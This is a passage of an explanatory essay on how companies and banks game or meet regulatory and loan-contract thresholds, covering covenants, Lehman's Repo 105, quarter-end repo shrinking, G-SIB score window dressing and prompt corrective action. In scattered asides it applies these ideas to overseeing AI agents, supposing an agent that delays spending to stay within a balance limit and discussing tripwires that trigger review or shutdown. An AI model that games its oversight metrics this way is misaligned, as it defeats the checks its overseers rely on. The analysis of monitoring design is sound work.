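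Other definitions can be just as generous. Some covenants set a minimum current ratio, which is current assets (cash and anything the company expects to turn into cash within a year) divided by the bills due in that time. Dyreng, Ferracuti and colleagues read the contracts behind apparent breaches that turned out to be false, and more than 95% of those contracts counted unused borrowing capacity as a current asset. A company with $8 million in current assets and $10 million in bills has a ratio of 0.8, but counting an unused $3 million credit line would raise it to 1.1. The company can pay its bills as long as the line stays open, though a worried lender may try to close it.

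The last two rows show an equity cure, in which the owner puts in money to fix or prevent a breach. The amount needed depends on how the contract treats that money. The owner needs $1.75 million to cure the breach by repaying debt, but only about $390,000 if the money counts as EBITDA, because each extra dollar of EBITDA allows the company $4.50 of debt. Either way, the company receives money from someone who probably knows it well and still thinks it is worth saving. Counting the money as earnings is harder to defend, because the business didn't earn it and may not receive it again.

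Contracts commonly limit how often an owner can do this and set a short deadline. DC Advisory's *The Borrower's Edge*, an adviser's report on the US private loan market, describes looser terms that let a borrower cure a breach at any time.

Companies can also avoid the test. A springing covenant applies only when the borrower has drawn more than a set share of a credit line at the end of a quarter, on the theory that the lender needs protection only when it has a lot of money at stake. Suppose a company has a $20 million credit line and its covenant applies above 40%, or $8 million. On June 28 it has drawn $9 million and its debt ratio is too high. If it repays $1.5 million the next day and borrows the money again on July 2, it saves a few days' interest and the lender can't test the ratio that quarter.

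### Accounting choices and real cuts

Managers can also change the figures through accounting choices. Company profits include accruals, which are estimates of income and costs that haven't yet turned into cash. If a manager assumes that fewer customers will fail to pay, the company reports a higher profit even though it hasn't brought in more money.

*CovenantAI* (Saunders, Steffen and Verhoff, 2025) traces this research to two 1994 papers, one by Mark DeFond and James Jiambalvo and the other by Amy Sweeney. Both studied companies that had broken covenants and reported that managers had used accounting choices to make their figures look better. Such samples leave out any companies that used the same methods and avoided a breach, so they are a poor guide to how well the methods work.

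A wallet balance contains no estimates, so an AI agent couldn't raise it this way, but it could delay spending, as companies do. In its 2010 annual report, the electronics maker Vishay Intertechnology listed "deferral of capital expenditures and other discretionary spending" among its ways of staying within its covenants. Companies near a covenant that restricts dividends have tended to cut or skip the dividend, and have relied much less on their accounting.

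Cuts like these are real, but they aren't always an improvement. Cutting waste makes a company safer for its lender. Skipping machine maintenance has the same effect on the covenant ratio, so the company passes this quarter's test, but it may be in worse shape next year.

*Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance* (Dyreng, Hillegeist and Penalva, 2022) compares companies that breached a covenant with companies that faced a similar risk but didn't breach. Shareholders lost money after a breach because lenders seemed to use their new power to secure repayment at shareholders' expense. On average, shareholders were better off when a company at high risk used accruals to avoid a breach than when a company breached without trying to manage its earnings. They were worse off when a company changed its operations to raise profits and breached anyway.

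So gaming a covenant can benefit the owners, and isn't necessarily a way for managers to protect their own jobs. That makes it harder to stop, because the owners would normally supervise the managers.

Some of the bunching just inside covenant thresholds may come from better management rather than gaming. Spyridopoulos found in *Tough Love* that stricter covenants caused companies to become more profitable and cut their operating costs. The effect appeared only in poorly governed companies, such as those without a large shareholder or with little competition. Covenants seem to have imposed discipline that these companies otherwise lacked.

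### What changes after a breach

In 2008, Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts reported that companies invest less after breaching a covenant. They attributed the drop to lenders, who can threaten to call in the loan and so influence how managers run the company. They compared companies just on either side of the threshold. If those companies are otherwise alike, any sudden difference in investment at the threshold should be due to the breach.

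Dyreng, Ferracuti and colleagues found the same overall drop but no sudden change at the threshold. In the table above, average investment falls by about one percentage point between the two groups furthest from a breach, and by only 0.4 points at the threshold. When they looked only at cases within 50% of the threshold, the estimated effect of a breach disappeared. They conclude that the original finding can't show that breaches cause companies to invest less.

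The data include only 35 company-quarters slightly beyond the threshold, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. But the pattern fits what Vishay told its investors. Much of the cutting seems to happen while a company is still within its limit, so an overseer who starts watching only after a breach would miss it.

Other large changes follow breaches. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, studied a large sample of breaches by US public companies. Immediately after a breach, companies replaced their chief executives more often, hired more turnaround specialists, made fewer acquisitions and sharply reduced their debt. Their operating performance and market value then improved. Lenders may have caused some of this improvement, though a company is also quite likely to do better after a terrible year.

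This evidence seems to conflict with the finding by Dyreng, Hillegeist and Penalva that breaches are costly for shareholders. Both may be true, because a company can do better than it did before its breach and still leave its shareholders worse off than if it had narrowly avoided the breach.

### Why lenders set tight limits and forgive breaches

Lenders choose thresholds that many healthy companies will cross, then excuse most of those companies. This makes sense if a breach is meant to start a conversation. The law firm Sidley, in *Private Credit Perspectives* (2026), describes covenants as early warnings that get lenders and borrowers talking while there is still time to fix the problem.

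Griffin and colleagues measured how well the warnings work. They read the filings that US public companies made after new breaches between 1997 and 2019. They counted a company as distressed if the lender raised the interest rate, reduced its lending, demanded repayment or forced the company to sell assets or raise money. They counted a breach as a false alarm if the lender simply waived it, and as a miss any company that went bankrupt within a year without breaching a covenant.

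In any given year, 2.5% of companies were distressed and breached a covenant, 2.9% breached one without being distressed (false alarms), and 1.1% were distressed but did not breach (misses). More than half of the breaches were false alarms, even though covenants flagged about 70% of distressed companies and only 3% of healthy ones. Healthy companies outnumbered distressed ones by about 27 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produced many false alarms.

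Griffin and colleagues model the choice of threshold as a trade-off between the two errors. The lender and borrower choose it to minimize

(1 − D) · FPR · C_FP + D · (1 − TPR) · C_FN

Here *D* is the share of companies in distress. FPR is the share of healthy companies that breach, and TPR is the share of distressed companies that breach. C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, and C_FN is the cost of a miss.

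The rates they estimated for different periods can show how the trade-off works. In the late 1990s, covenants caught just over 70% of distressed companies and flagged about 5% of healthy ones. By the end of the 2010s, they caught about 50% and flagged 0.5%. Applied to 1,000 companies of which 36 are distressed, the two sets of rates give these results:

| | Tight limit (1990s rates) | Loose limit (2010s rates) |
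|---|---|---|
| Distressed companies caught | 25 | 18 |
| Distressed companies missed | 11 | 18 |
| Healthy companies flagged | 48 | 5 |

The tight limit catches seven more distressed companies but raises 43 more false alarms. It is worth having if a miss does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm, which is probably the case when a false alarm means a few meetings and a legal fee. If every breach led to foreclosure, a false alarm would ruin a healthy company, and the loose limit would be better.

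How tight a threshold should be therefore depends on what crossing it triggers. A tripwire that starts a review of the agent can be tight, but one that shuts the agent down automatically needs a looser threshold and will miss more of the agents it was meant to catch.

Dyreng, Ferracuti and Morris (2025), in *Renegotiation Costs and Debt Contract Design*, tested part of this reasoning using a tax change that made renegotiation cheaper. They found that the change led lenders and borrowers to agree on tighter limits, with a higher initial chance of a breach, and to make less use of clauses that automatically change the interest rate as the borrower's finances change.

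Creditors can lose money when a distressed company doesn't breach a covenant before it fails. Griffin and colleagues looked at 403 bankruptcies, about half of which followed a breach reported within the previous year. When there was no such breach, creditors recovered roughly 10 percentage points less of what they were owed. The average recovery in the wider database was 54%. The gap may exist because a breach gives creditors early warning. It may also exist because companies that collapse suddenly, perhaps because of fraud, are less likely to breach a covenant first and may have less left for creditors to recover.

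Some earlier research suggested that lenders ignored about 90% of breaches. Dyreng, Ferracuti and colleagues reproduced that figure, then removed apparent breaches that hadn't happened. Companies had publicly disclosed about 94% of the rest. So lenders do notice breaches, and often excuse them after reviewing them.

Leaving the decision to a lender is also risky, because lenders have their own interests. Griffin and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and Antonio Falato, who found that in the 2008 financial crisis, lenders in poor financial health were more likely than healthier ones to cut a company's credit after a breach, even when the company was sound. The breach gave them an excuse to save money for themselves. Someone reviewing an AI agent after a tripwire could face a similar conflict, for instance if their firm competes with the agent or takes a share of its income.

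### Fewer breaches and looser loans

Breaches have become much rarer. Griffin and colleagues found that the share of US public companies reporting one peaked at 18% during the 2001 recession, fell to about 5% by 2012, and stayed there until 2019. The average loan had 2.75 financial covenants in the late 1990s but just over 1.5 by 2016, and the tightest remaining covenant had about three times as much slack.

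Most of the decline in violations is probably harmless. Fewer false alarms account for 61% of it, fewer distressed companies for 25%, and covenants catching a smaller share of the companies in trouble for only 14%. Borrowers had become larger, and more of the lenders were dispersed investors, who find it harder to agree on a waiver and so have more reason to avoid false alarms. Lenders had also moved from covenants based on assets and debts to ones based on cash flow, which separated healthy from distressed companies slightly better. Griffin and colleagues found no sign that bunching had increased, so better gaming doesn't seem to explain the trend. But they think covenants loosened after 2012 partly because investors were unusually willing to lend.

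Counts of breaches also leave out those that lenders and borrowers prevent by changing the contract in time. Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to find these cases in the filings of 11,851 US companies from 1996 to 2022. The model sorted covenant problems by outcome, from contract changes made before any breach to breaches still unresolved two quarters later. Unresolved breaches fell from around 5% of companies a year in the early 2000s to about 1%. Contract changes made before a breach stayed at around 10% throughout.

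Saunders and colleagues tracked loan prices over the 100 days before each event. Prices hardly moved when the lender changed the terms before a breach, but fell markedly when the change came afterwards or the breach went unresolved. This doesn't prove that asking for relief early protects the loan, because borrowers that ask early may be healthier than those that wait.

Most large loans no longer have maintenance covenants. ABF Journal's *The Covenant Divide* reports that about 90% of large leveraged loans (loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt) had none through the third quarter of 2025, although lenders to smaller companies still insist on them. A loan without maintenance covenants may still restrict the borrower when it does something specific, such as taking on new debt or buying another company. Those restrictions don't apply if the company gets into trouble without doing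 any of these things.

Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, has moved the same way. The software company Allvue estimates in its *Private Credit Monitor* that about half of the private loans made in 2022 and 2023 lacked maintenance covenants, and that the share has risen since. DC Advisory cites an index that scores how well loan documents protect lenders, from 1 (most protective) to 5 (least). The index reached 3.14 in the third quarter of 2025, the weakest protection on record.

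The covenants that remain may also restrain borrowers less. *Dealmaking Competition Erodes Junk Loans’ Last Line of Defense* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Moody's sampled more than a hundred leveraged loans from 2024 and 2025 and found some maintenance covenants so loose that they allowed the excessive debt they are meant to prevent. Lenders had accepted looser terms because they were competing for deals.

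Even so, more companies are now breaching their covenants. Noto (2026) reports in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* that private credit defaults nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey. Covenant breaches drove the rise, not missed payments, and healthcare companies were hit hardest. The rise is a sign of stress, but it also means many lenders got a warning while their borrowers were still paying.

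Loans without covenants can't give that warning, so a portfolio can have fewer reported defaults just because its contracts contain fewer tests. Lenders can also keep reported defaults down by rewriting a loan before the borrower breaches it. Mergers & Acquisitions' *How to Measure Trouble in 'Performing' Private Debt* (2026) therefore suggests that investors may start to focus less on defaults and more on how often lenders have to rewrite their loans.

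## What do banks do near reporting dates and size thresholds?

A company close to a covenant limit may repay its credit line for a few days around the test. Large banks do something similar with far bigger sums, because regulators often measure them on a day known in advance. Improving a reported figure around the measurement date and then reversing the change is called window dressing.

The bank rules in this section encourage banks to look smaller, whereas covenants mostly encourage borrowers to look more profitable. The bank rules are therefore more like a maximum on an agent's balance than a minimum.

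### One day in ninety

Suppose a bank holds assets of 100 on every day of a 90-day quarter except the last, when it holds 60. It has capital of 5, which is the owners' money that can absorb losses. A regulator who looks only at the last day sees capital equal to 8.3% of assets. Over the whole quarter, the bank's assets averaged 99.6, and its capital was 5.0% of that average.

The bank gave up one day's income on 40 of assets, and its reported size fell by 40. If the regulator used the daily average, giving up the same income would lower the reported size by only 0.44. To report 60, the bank would have to stay at 60 for the whole quarter. Daily averaging therefore makes each unit of reduction in reported size cost ninety times as much in lost income.

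A bank can let very short loans lapse, but it can't call in its mortgages for a day. Many of these short loans are repurchase agreements, or repos, in which one party sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, for slightly more. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) gives the example of a dealer that borrows $10,000,000 overnight at 2% a year. The dealer hands over US Treasury notes worth $10,101,010 and pays $10,000,556 to get them back. The extra 1% of securities, called the haircut, protects the lender if the dealer fails.

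Dealers often borrow cash this way and lend it to clients such as hedge funds. If a dealer stops both the borrowing and the lending for one night, its balance sheet shrinks at once.

A dip at the end of a quarter can also have ordinary causes, such as customers doing less business over Christmas or companies withdrawing cash to pay taxes and dividends. Even when the bank causes the dip, the reported figure can be accurate. A bank that sells bonds on June 30 and buys similar ones on July 1, without having committed to do so, has reported its June 30 position truthfully. The figure misleads only people who take it as typical of the quarter, including any regulator who uses it to set the bank's capital for a year. But a bank that has already promised to buy the bonds back at a fixed price carries much the same risk as the day before, and its accounts understate its debt if they leave out that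 promise.

### Lehman's Repo 105

The US investment bank Lehman Brothers hid such debts in the year before its bankruptcy in September 2008. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) reconstructed the scheme for the bankruptcy court from internal emails, balance sheets and interviews.

From mid-2007, investors and rating agencies pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman reported a "net leverage" ratio, roughly its assets divided by its shareholders' money, with some low-risk assets left out. The direct way to lower it was to sell property and risky loans. But Lehman could no longer sell many of these without large losses, and low sale prices would have cast doubt on the value of everything it kept. It relied instead on a transaction known inside the firm as Repo 105:

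1. Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash it received. It agreed to take them back, usually after seven to ten days.
2. Because the haircut was larger than normal, Lehman recorded the deal as a sale. The bonds left its balance sheet, and its duty to repay the cash did not appear as a debt.
3. Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts, so its reported assets and reported debts both fell.
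4. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed money, repaid the cash with interest and put the bonds back on its books.

A version for shares used a haircut of at least 8%. Valukas gives these totals for both:

| Quarter-end | Securities removed | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 29, 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
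| May 31, 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In its working papers, Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, usually treated a change of 0.1 in this ratio as material. Repo 105 lowered the ratio by 1.7 to 1.9 points, which made Lehman look safer on each reporting date. It explains almost none of the improvement between dates, though, because the ratio without Repo 105 also fell by about four points.

Lehman's daily figures show how closely it timed these deals. The amount outstanding fell from $49.1 billion at the end of February to $12.8 billion by March 14. It was $24.7 billion on April 30, $39.2 billion on May 27 and $50.4 billion on May 30.

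The evidence of Lehman's motive is unusually direct. Lehman used Repo 105 even though it could have arranged cheaper, ordinary repos with the same securities and mostly the same counterparties. Martin Kelly, who oversaw Lehman's accounts, told Valukas that the only motive was to shrink the balance sheet. Bart McDade, later the firm's president, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in an email.

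Lehman's managers had set rules to limit sharp month-end peaks in the deals. The amount outstanding was supposed to stay at about 80% of the month-end figure, and the month-end figure was not supposed to exceed 120% of the daily average. The firm regularly broke both rules. Valukas found no reason for them except to keep the deals from attracting attention. An outsider with daily figures could have used the same comparison to spot the peaks, but the regulators, rating agencies and directors didn't know the deals existed.

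Lehman couldn't find a US law firm to approve treating the deals as sales, so it made them through its London affiliate, relying on an opinion under English law. Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to bring a claim that Lehman had made its accounts misleading by not disclosing this treatment. He did not decide whether the treatment itself met the accounting standard.

One firm's record can't show how common such schemes were. Lehman's staff believed that by December 2007 none of their main rivals still used one. The record also doesn't show that Repo 105 caused Lehman's collapse.

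### Banks that shrink every quarter

Munyan looked for a wider pattern in confidential daily records of the US tri-party repo market, where a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender. The records run from July 2008 to July 2014, when dealers borrowed about $1.7 trillion a day. They allow a comparison between US banks, which had to report quarterly averages as well as figures for the last day of the quarter, and foreign banks, which reported only the last-day figures.

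| Dealers owned by banks from | Usual borrowing | Change five trading days before quarter-end | Change on the last day | Last-day change as a share of usual borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | $856 billion | −$48 billion | −$151 billion | −18% |
| Japan | $43 billion | −$4 billion | −$9 billion | −20% |
| United States | $725 billion | −$9 billion | −$11 billion | −2% |

(The "five trading days before" column counts the last day as the first of the five.) The US changes are too small to distinguish from chance. European dealers' borrowing fell at the end of all 24 quarters, while US dealers' borrowing rose in 13 and fell in 11. Much of the European borrowing returned on the first day of the new quarter.

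Munyan's evidence suggests that the lenders did not cause the drop by withdrawing their cash. Money market funds, which are among the main lenders, lost only about $12 billion to withdrawals on the last day of a quarter, less than a tenth of the fall in repo. They also had nearly $20 billion left that they couldn't invest. Dealers' borrowing costs, which would be expected to rise if cash were scarce, did not. When Munyan compared dealers that borrowed from the same lender, the European dealers' borrowing still fell by about 13%.

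Among European dealers, those whose parent banks had less capital cut their borrowing more, which fits an attempt to look safer. US dealers showed no such pattern. Munyan had no emails showing the motive, so had to infer it, and accepts that some other regulatory differences between foreign and US banks may also have played a part.

These dealers seem to have sold bonds and bought them again later, so they really were smaller on the reporting date. Munyan found no sign that they had copied Lehman by raising haircuts or committing to buy the securities back. They mainly gave up their safest holdings, which are the easiest to sell and replace. Repos backed by Treasuries and similar securities fell by $148 billion, while those backed by riskier assets fell by only $13 billion. A bank can therefore shrink a great deal while keeping most of its riskiest assets.

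Dealers' customers bear some of the cost. Dealers' net sales of bonds from US government-backed agencies were about $1.5 billion above normal on the last day of a quarter. Customers who sold these bonds to dealers in the quarter's final week pushed the price down by about 12% more than they usually would.

The practice continued after the study. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter‑End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (2017), banks from the euro area, Switzerland and Japan still reported their leverage as of the last day of the reporting period. The Federal Reserve (2025) describes a milder version at quarter-ends in 2023 and 2024, when both foreign and US dealers moved more of their lending into central clearing. There they can offset loans against borrowings and report only the difference, which makes their balance sheets look smaller even though clients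 probably keep their loans.

### A surcharge for being too important

Repo markets show how banks respond to reporting dates. A rule for the world's largest banks also has thresholds, which make it easier to tell window dressing from an ordinary seasonal lull.

Regulators call these banks global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, because if one failed, it could damage the whole financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, wants them to hold extra capital in proportion to that danger. It scores each bank on 13 indicators in five equally weighted groups: size, links with other financial firms, cross-border business, complexity, and how hard the bank would be to replace. Each indicator is the bank's share of the total for the world's largest banks. A bank with 2% of the total on every indicator would score 200 basis points, where a basis point is a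 hundredth of a percentage point.

The score places the bank in a bucket:

| Score (basis points) | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | None |
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets with the riskier ones counted more heavily. A bank with €600 billion of them has to hold another €3 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230. Most of the indicators are measured only on the last day of the bank's financial year.

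A bank can lower its score by cutting its derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The score counts the notional amount of privately traded derivatives, which is the sum used to calculate payments and is far larger than the money at risk. This indicator makes up 6.67% of the score, and the world total was about €632 trillion in mid-2022. A bank would therefore have to cut about €950 billion of notional to lower its score by one basis point through derivatives alone. That is a large cut, but a bank at 231 needs to lose only two basis points.

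### Do banks cut their scores at year-end?

Regulators don't measure banks' scores every quarter, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones. In *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018) did this for 97 euro area banks from late 2014 to the end of 2017. In the last quarter of the year, scores fell by 2.3 basis points at banks with no duty to report them, 5.5 at reporting banks that were not G-SIBs, and 13.9 at the eight G-SIBs. Among reporting banks, the drop was larger for those within 20 or 30 basis points of a threshold. Banks that did a lot of repo also cut their scores more, by about 7.3 basis points.

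A fall of 13.9 points is small relative to a 100-point bucket, but it is enough to move a bank near the lower edge into the bucket below. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, found that some G-SIBs in the European Union shrank enough to reduce their surcharge or avoid designation. In a later version, they reported that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 banks faced lower requirements than they would have if assessed on figures from neighbouring quarters, and three avoided designation.

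Neither study could firmly attribute the cuts to the surcharge. Year-end figures also feed into published accounts, bank taxes and contributions to the EU's fund for failing banks, so a large bank has several reasons to look small on December 31. G-SIBs also do more trading than other banks, and trading positions are easier to shrink.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, had better data. They used quarterly figures for 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022, starting several years before the surcharge began to take effect in 2016. They compared banks near a threshold with banks further away, before and after the surcharge came in. The other year-end incentives apply to both groups, so they shouldn't produce a gap that opens only after 2016.

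The two groups had behaved much alike beforehand, but afterwards the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives much more at year-end. Naylor and colleagues attribute cuts of about €30 trillion a year to the surcharge, which is 5% of the world total and around half of the year-end drop. The results for repo also suggested larger cuts by banks near a threshold, but they were less reliable.

At €950 billion per basis point, €30 trillion in cuts lowers scores by a total of about 32 basis points, spread across all the banks that made cuts. Each bank's score therefore changes little unless the bank also trims other indicators. Banks that each want a small reduction in their scores can together cause a large disturbance in a market.

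Two findings support the idea that banks were responding to the surcharge. Some banks face a separate domestic surcharge that is higher than their G-SIB one, so a lower score would not reduce their requirement, and these banks window-dressed less on average. Banks that expected to land just below a threshold also cut back much more than banks that expected to land just above it. Supervisors can move a bank up a bucket if they think its score understates its importance, and Naylor and colleagues suggest that banks just above a threshold expect this and so don't try to lower their scores. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, supervisors' discretion removed some of the reward for manipulating the score.

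A possible weakness of the design is that Naylor and colleagues judged how close a bank was to a threshold partly from its previous official score, which was also a year-end figure. A bank that window-dresses every year to stay just under a threshold would therefore count as "near" because of the window-dressing itself. The result held under other definitions of closeness, but most of those would start from the same official scores.

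Kamil Pliszka and Carina Schlam of Germany's central bank found the same pattern more recently in a global sample. The economics blogger himaginary (2025) quotes their summary in *G-SIBsはウィンドウ・ドレッシング行動を取っているか?*. G-SIBs cut the relevant exposures at year-end by roughly twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year. The cuts were largest at banks near a threshold or with a high surcharge.

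Each bank's score is its share of a total, so one bank's window dressing raises the other banks' scores. Banks that mainly take deposits and make household loans can't shrink for a night, so they look more important than they are. Similarly, an agent near a ceiling on its share of some total could exceed it because others shrank, even if the agent itself hadn't changed.

### Replacing the snapshot with an average

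The Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" in 2018. The next year it asked banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar trades alongside the quarter-end leverage figures. In March 2024 it proposed basing G-SIB scores on averages over the year. Central Banking's *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* links the proposal to the Committee's finding that banks made sizeable adjustments around year-end, particularly in derivatives.

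How much an average helps depends on how many days go into it. Take the bank from the earlier example, which normally holds 100 and can drop to 60 for a day:

| What the regulator uses | Figure if the bank shrinks only on December 31 | Days it must shrink to report 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end | 60 | 1 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 90 | 4 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 96.7 | 12 |
| Daily average | 99.9 | 365 |

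An average of a few known dates is still easy to game. Munyan warned of this in 2015, when regulators outside the United States planned to base a new leverage ratio on month-ends. Munyan argued that banks that already shrank every quarter would probably do so every month, and so more often disrupt the lenders who depend on them.

The main argument against daily averages is the work they require. A bank has to calculate every indicator each day, across subsidiaries in many countries, and some indicators are hard to value that often. Naylor and colleagues acknowledge this burden, so they thought regulators needed firm evidence that the surcharge was to blame. An average also reacts slowly. If a bank really doubled in size in December, its average for that year would rise only slightly.

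### Ceilings on size

US law has also used simpler thresholds than the G-SIB score, based on assets alone. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set them at $10 billion and $50 billion. Above $10 billion, a bank was supervised by a new federal consumer regulator and had a cap on the fees it earned when customers paid by debit card. Above $50 billion, it had to undergo stress tests run by the Federal Reserve and plan for its own orderly failure.

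Each line was a notch, like the old Pakistani tax brackets. Suppose a bank with $9.9 billion of assets earns 1% on them, or $99 million a year, and would lose $20 million a year to the fee cap once it crossed the line. Growing to $10.1 billion would earn it an extra $2 million but cost it $20 million. It would need $11.9 billion of assets to get back to $99 million. The bank does best to stay below the line or grow well past it, and a merger is the quickest way to grow that much.

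For several years, New York Community Bancorp kept its average assets just under the $50 billion threshold. In 2015 it agreed to buy a rival, Astoria Financial, which would have taken it well over the threshold, but the two banks called off the deal the following year. We can't tell from one bank how much the threshold slowed lending across the country, and a bank may also grow slowly because it sees few good loans to make.

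A bank that holds back growth in this way hides nothing, because it is smaller every day of the year, which is what a size limit is meant to reward. Its customers may lose out if it turns down sound loans to stay below the threshold.

The way the law measured size affected whether a bank had to limit its growth. Whether the debit-card cap applied depended on a bank's assets on December 31, so a bank with $10.2 billion in November could avoid the cap by selling $300 million of loans before the new year and buying similar ones in January. The $50 billion threshold used a four-quarter average, so a single December sale would have had much less effect.

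In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion, while letting the Federal Reserve apply many of the stricter rules from $100 billion. Congress left the debit-card threshold at $10 billion. New York Community bought Flagstar Bank in 2022 and much of the failed Signature Bank in 2023, which took it past $100 billion. In January 2024 it cut its dividend to build up capital, partly because it now had to meet the rules for larger banks, and its share price collapsed.

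## Do automatic limits on weak banks act in time?

US law sets a minimum for banks' capital, which works much like a floor on an agent's balance. Under a rule called prompt corrective action, regulators restrict a bank more tightly as its capital falls and eventually close it. Congress created the rule in 1991, and it is probably the longest-running of its kind.

### The five categories

A bank with $1 billion of assets and $60 million of capital has a leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets) of 6%. If it writes off $25 million of bad loans, its capital falls to $35 million and its assets to $975 million, so the ratio drops to 3.6%. If it writes off $45 million instead, the ratio drops to 1.6%.

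The rule uses three other ratios as well, each of which divides a measure of capital by risk-weighted assets. The strictest measure, common equity Tier 1 (CET1), is mainly common shares and retained profits. Tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital adds some long-term debt and loss reserves. These are the current thresholds in the FDIC's *Authority, purpose, scope, other supervisory authority, disclosure of capital categories*, a regulation of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits:

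| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | CET1 | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

A bank has to pass all four tests to count as well or adequately capitalized. It is critically undercapitalized if its tangible equity, roughly the owners' money without intangibles such as goodwill, is 2% of its assets or less. The bank in the example would be undercapitalized after the smaller loss and critically undercapitalized after the larger one. The leverage ratio normally uses average assets over the quarter, so a bank can hardly raise it by shrinking its assets for a day.

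The statute, *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* of the U.S. Code, forbids any bank to pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. Other restrictions depend on the category:

| Category | Main restrictions |
|---|---|
| Undercapitalized | The bank must write a recovery plan. It can't grow unless regulators have accepted the plan, and it needs approval to open branches, buy companies or enter new lines of business. |
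| Significantly undercapitalized | Senior executives get no bonus or raise without approval. Regulators must also take at least one further step, such as ordering the bank to raise capital, capping the interest it pays on deposits or replacing its managers. |
| Critically undercapitalized | Regulators have 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank and sells it or winds it up. |

Several of these limits are meant to stop a weak bank from "gambling for resurrection", which means taking large risks in the hope of recovering. Insured depositors have little reason to care how risky a bank is, so a failing bank can attract many new deposits by offering high interest, then gamble with the money. The limits on growth and deposit rates make that harder, and regulators cannot accept a recovery plan that would appreciably increase the bank's risk.

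The law also requires any company that controls the bank to guarantee the recovery plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets, until the bank has been adequately capitalized for four quarters in a row. A loan that raises the bank's capital ratio for a few days would not end the guarantee.

The bank's regulator can take another course instead of meeting the 90-day deadline if the FDIC agrees, but it must justify that choice again every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter that begins after 270 days, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets a list of conditions and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

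### Why Congress took the decision away from supervisors

Between 1980 and 1994, 1,617 US banks and 1,295 savings and loan associations (lenders that mostly financed housing) closed or needed financial help, at a cost of $197.6 billion. Supervisors had let many troubled institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, gives this leniency as one reason for the 1991 law.

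GAO, the audit office of Congress, studied 72 banks that were struggling to meet their capital requirements. In about half of them, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the cause of the shortage, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991). Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with a bank's managers. In testimony also titled *Bank Supervision*, GAO judged that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases.

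GAO proposed a "tripwire" system in which the earliest tripwires would respond to unsafe practices while a bank still looked healthy. Regulators objected that no number could measure the quality of management, and that they needed discretion to judge each bank on its facts. GAO replied that tripwires would reduce discretion but not eliminate it.

Congress adopted the capital thresholds and told regulators to set numerical standards for earnings and loan quality. In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement that these standards be numerical. Regulators then issued broad guidelines, which left capital as the only measure that automatically triggered restrictions.

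### How the rule did after 2007

Few banks failed in the rule's first fifteen years, so the financial crisis was its first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that became undercapitalized or worse between January 2006 and September 2010:

| Position at the end of September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
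| Dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and off both lists | 30 |

Another 25 banks failed without first becoming undercapitalized. The 270 banks that triggered the rule and then failed all cost the insurance fund money, though the rule was supposed to make regulators act while a bank could still cover its own losses. The fund fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to about negative $21 billion at the end of 2009. The inspectors general later put the cost of 325 failures from 2006 to 2010 at $82.4 billion.

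The median loss was 27.7% of assets at failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1% at those that hadn't. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The comparison is weak because only 25 banks hadn't gone through the process, and they tended to be larger. It also doesn't measure how all of these banks would have fared without the rule.

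Congress had expected a weak bank to move down through the categories one at a time, giving each set of restrictions time to work. The inspectors general found that only 22 of 108 failed banks had passed through all three undercapitalized levels. Twenty fell straight from well or adequately capitalized to critically undercapitalized. Regulators told both groups of auditors that the rule was not suited to such a sudden downturn.

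### Why capital falls late

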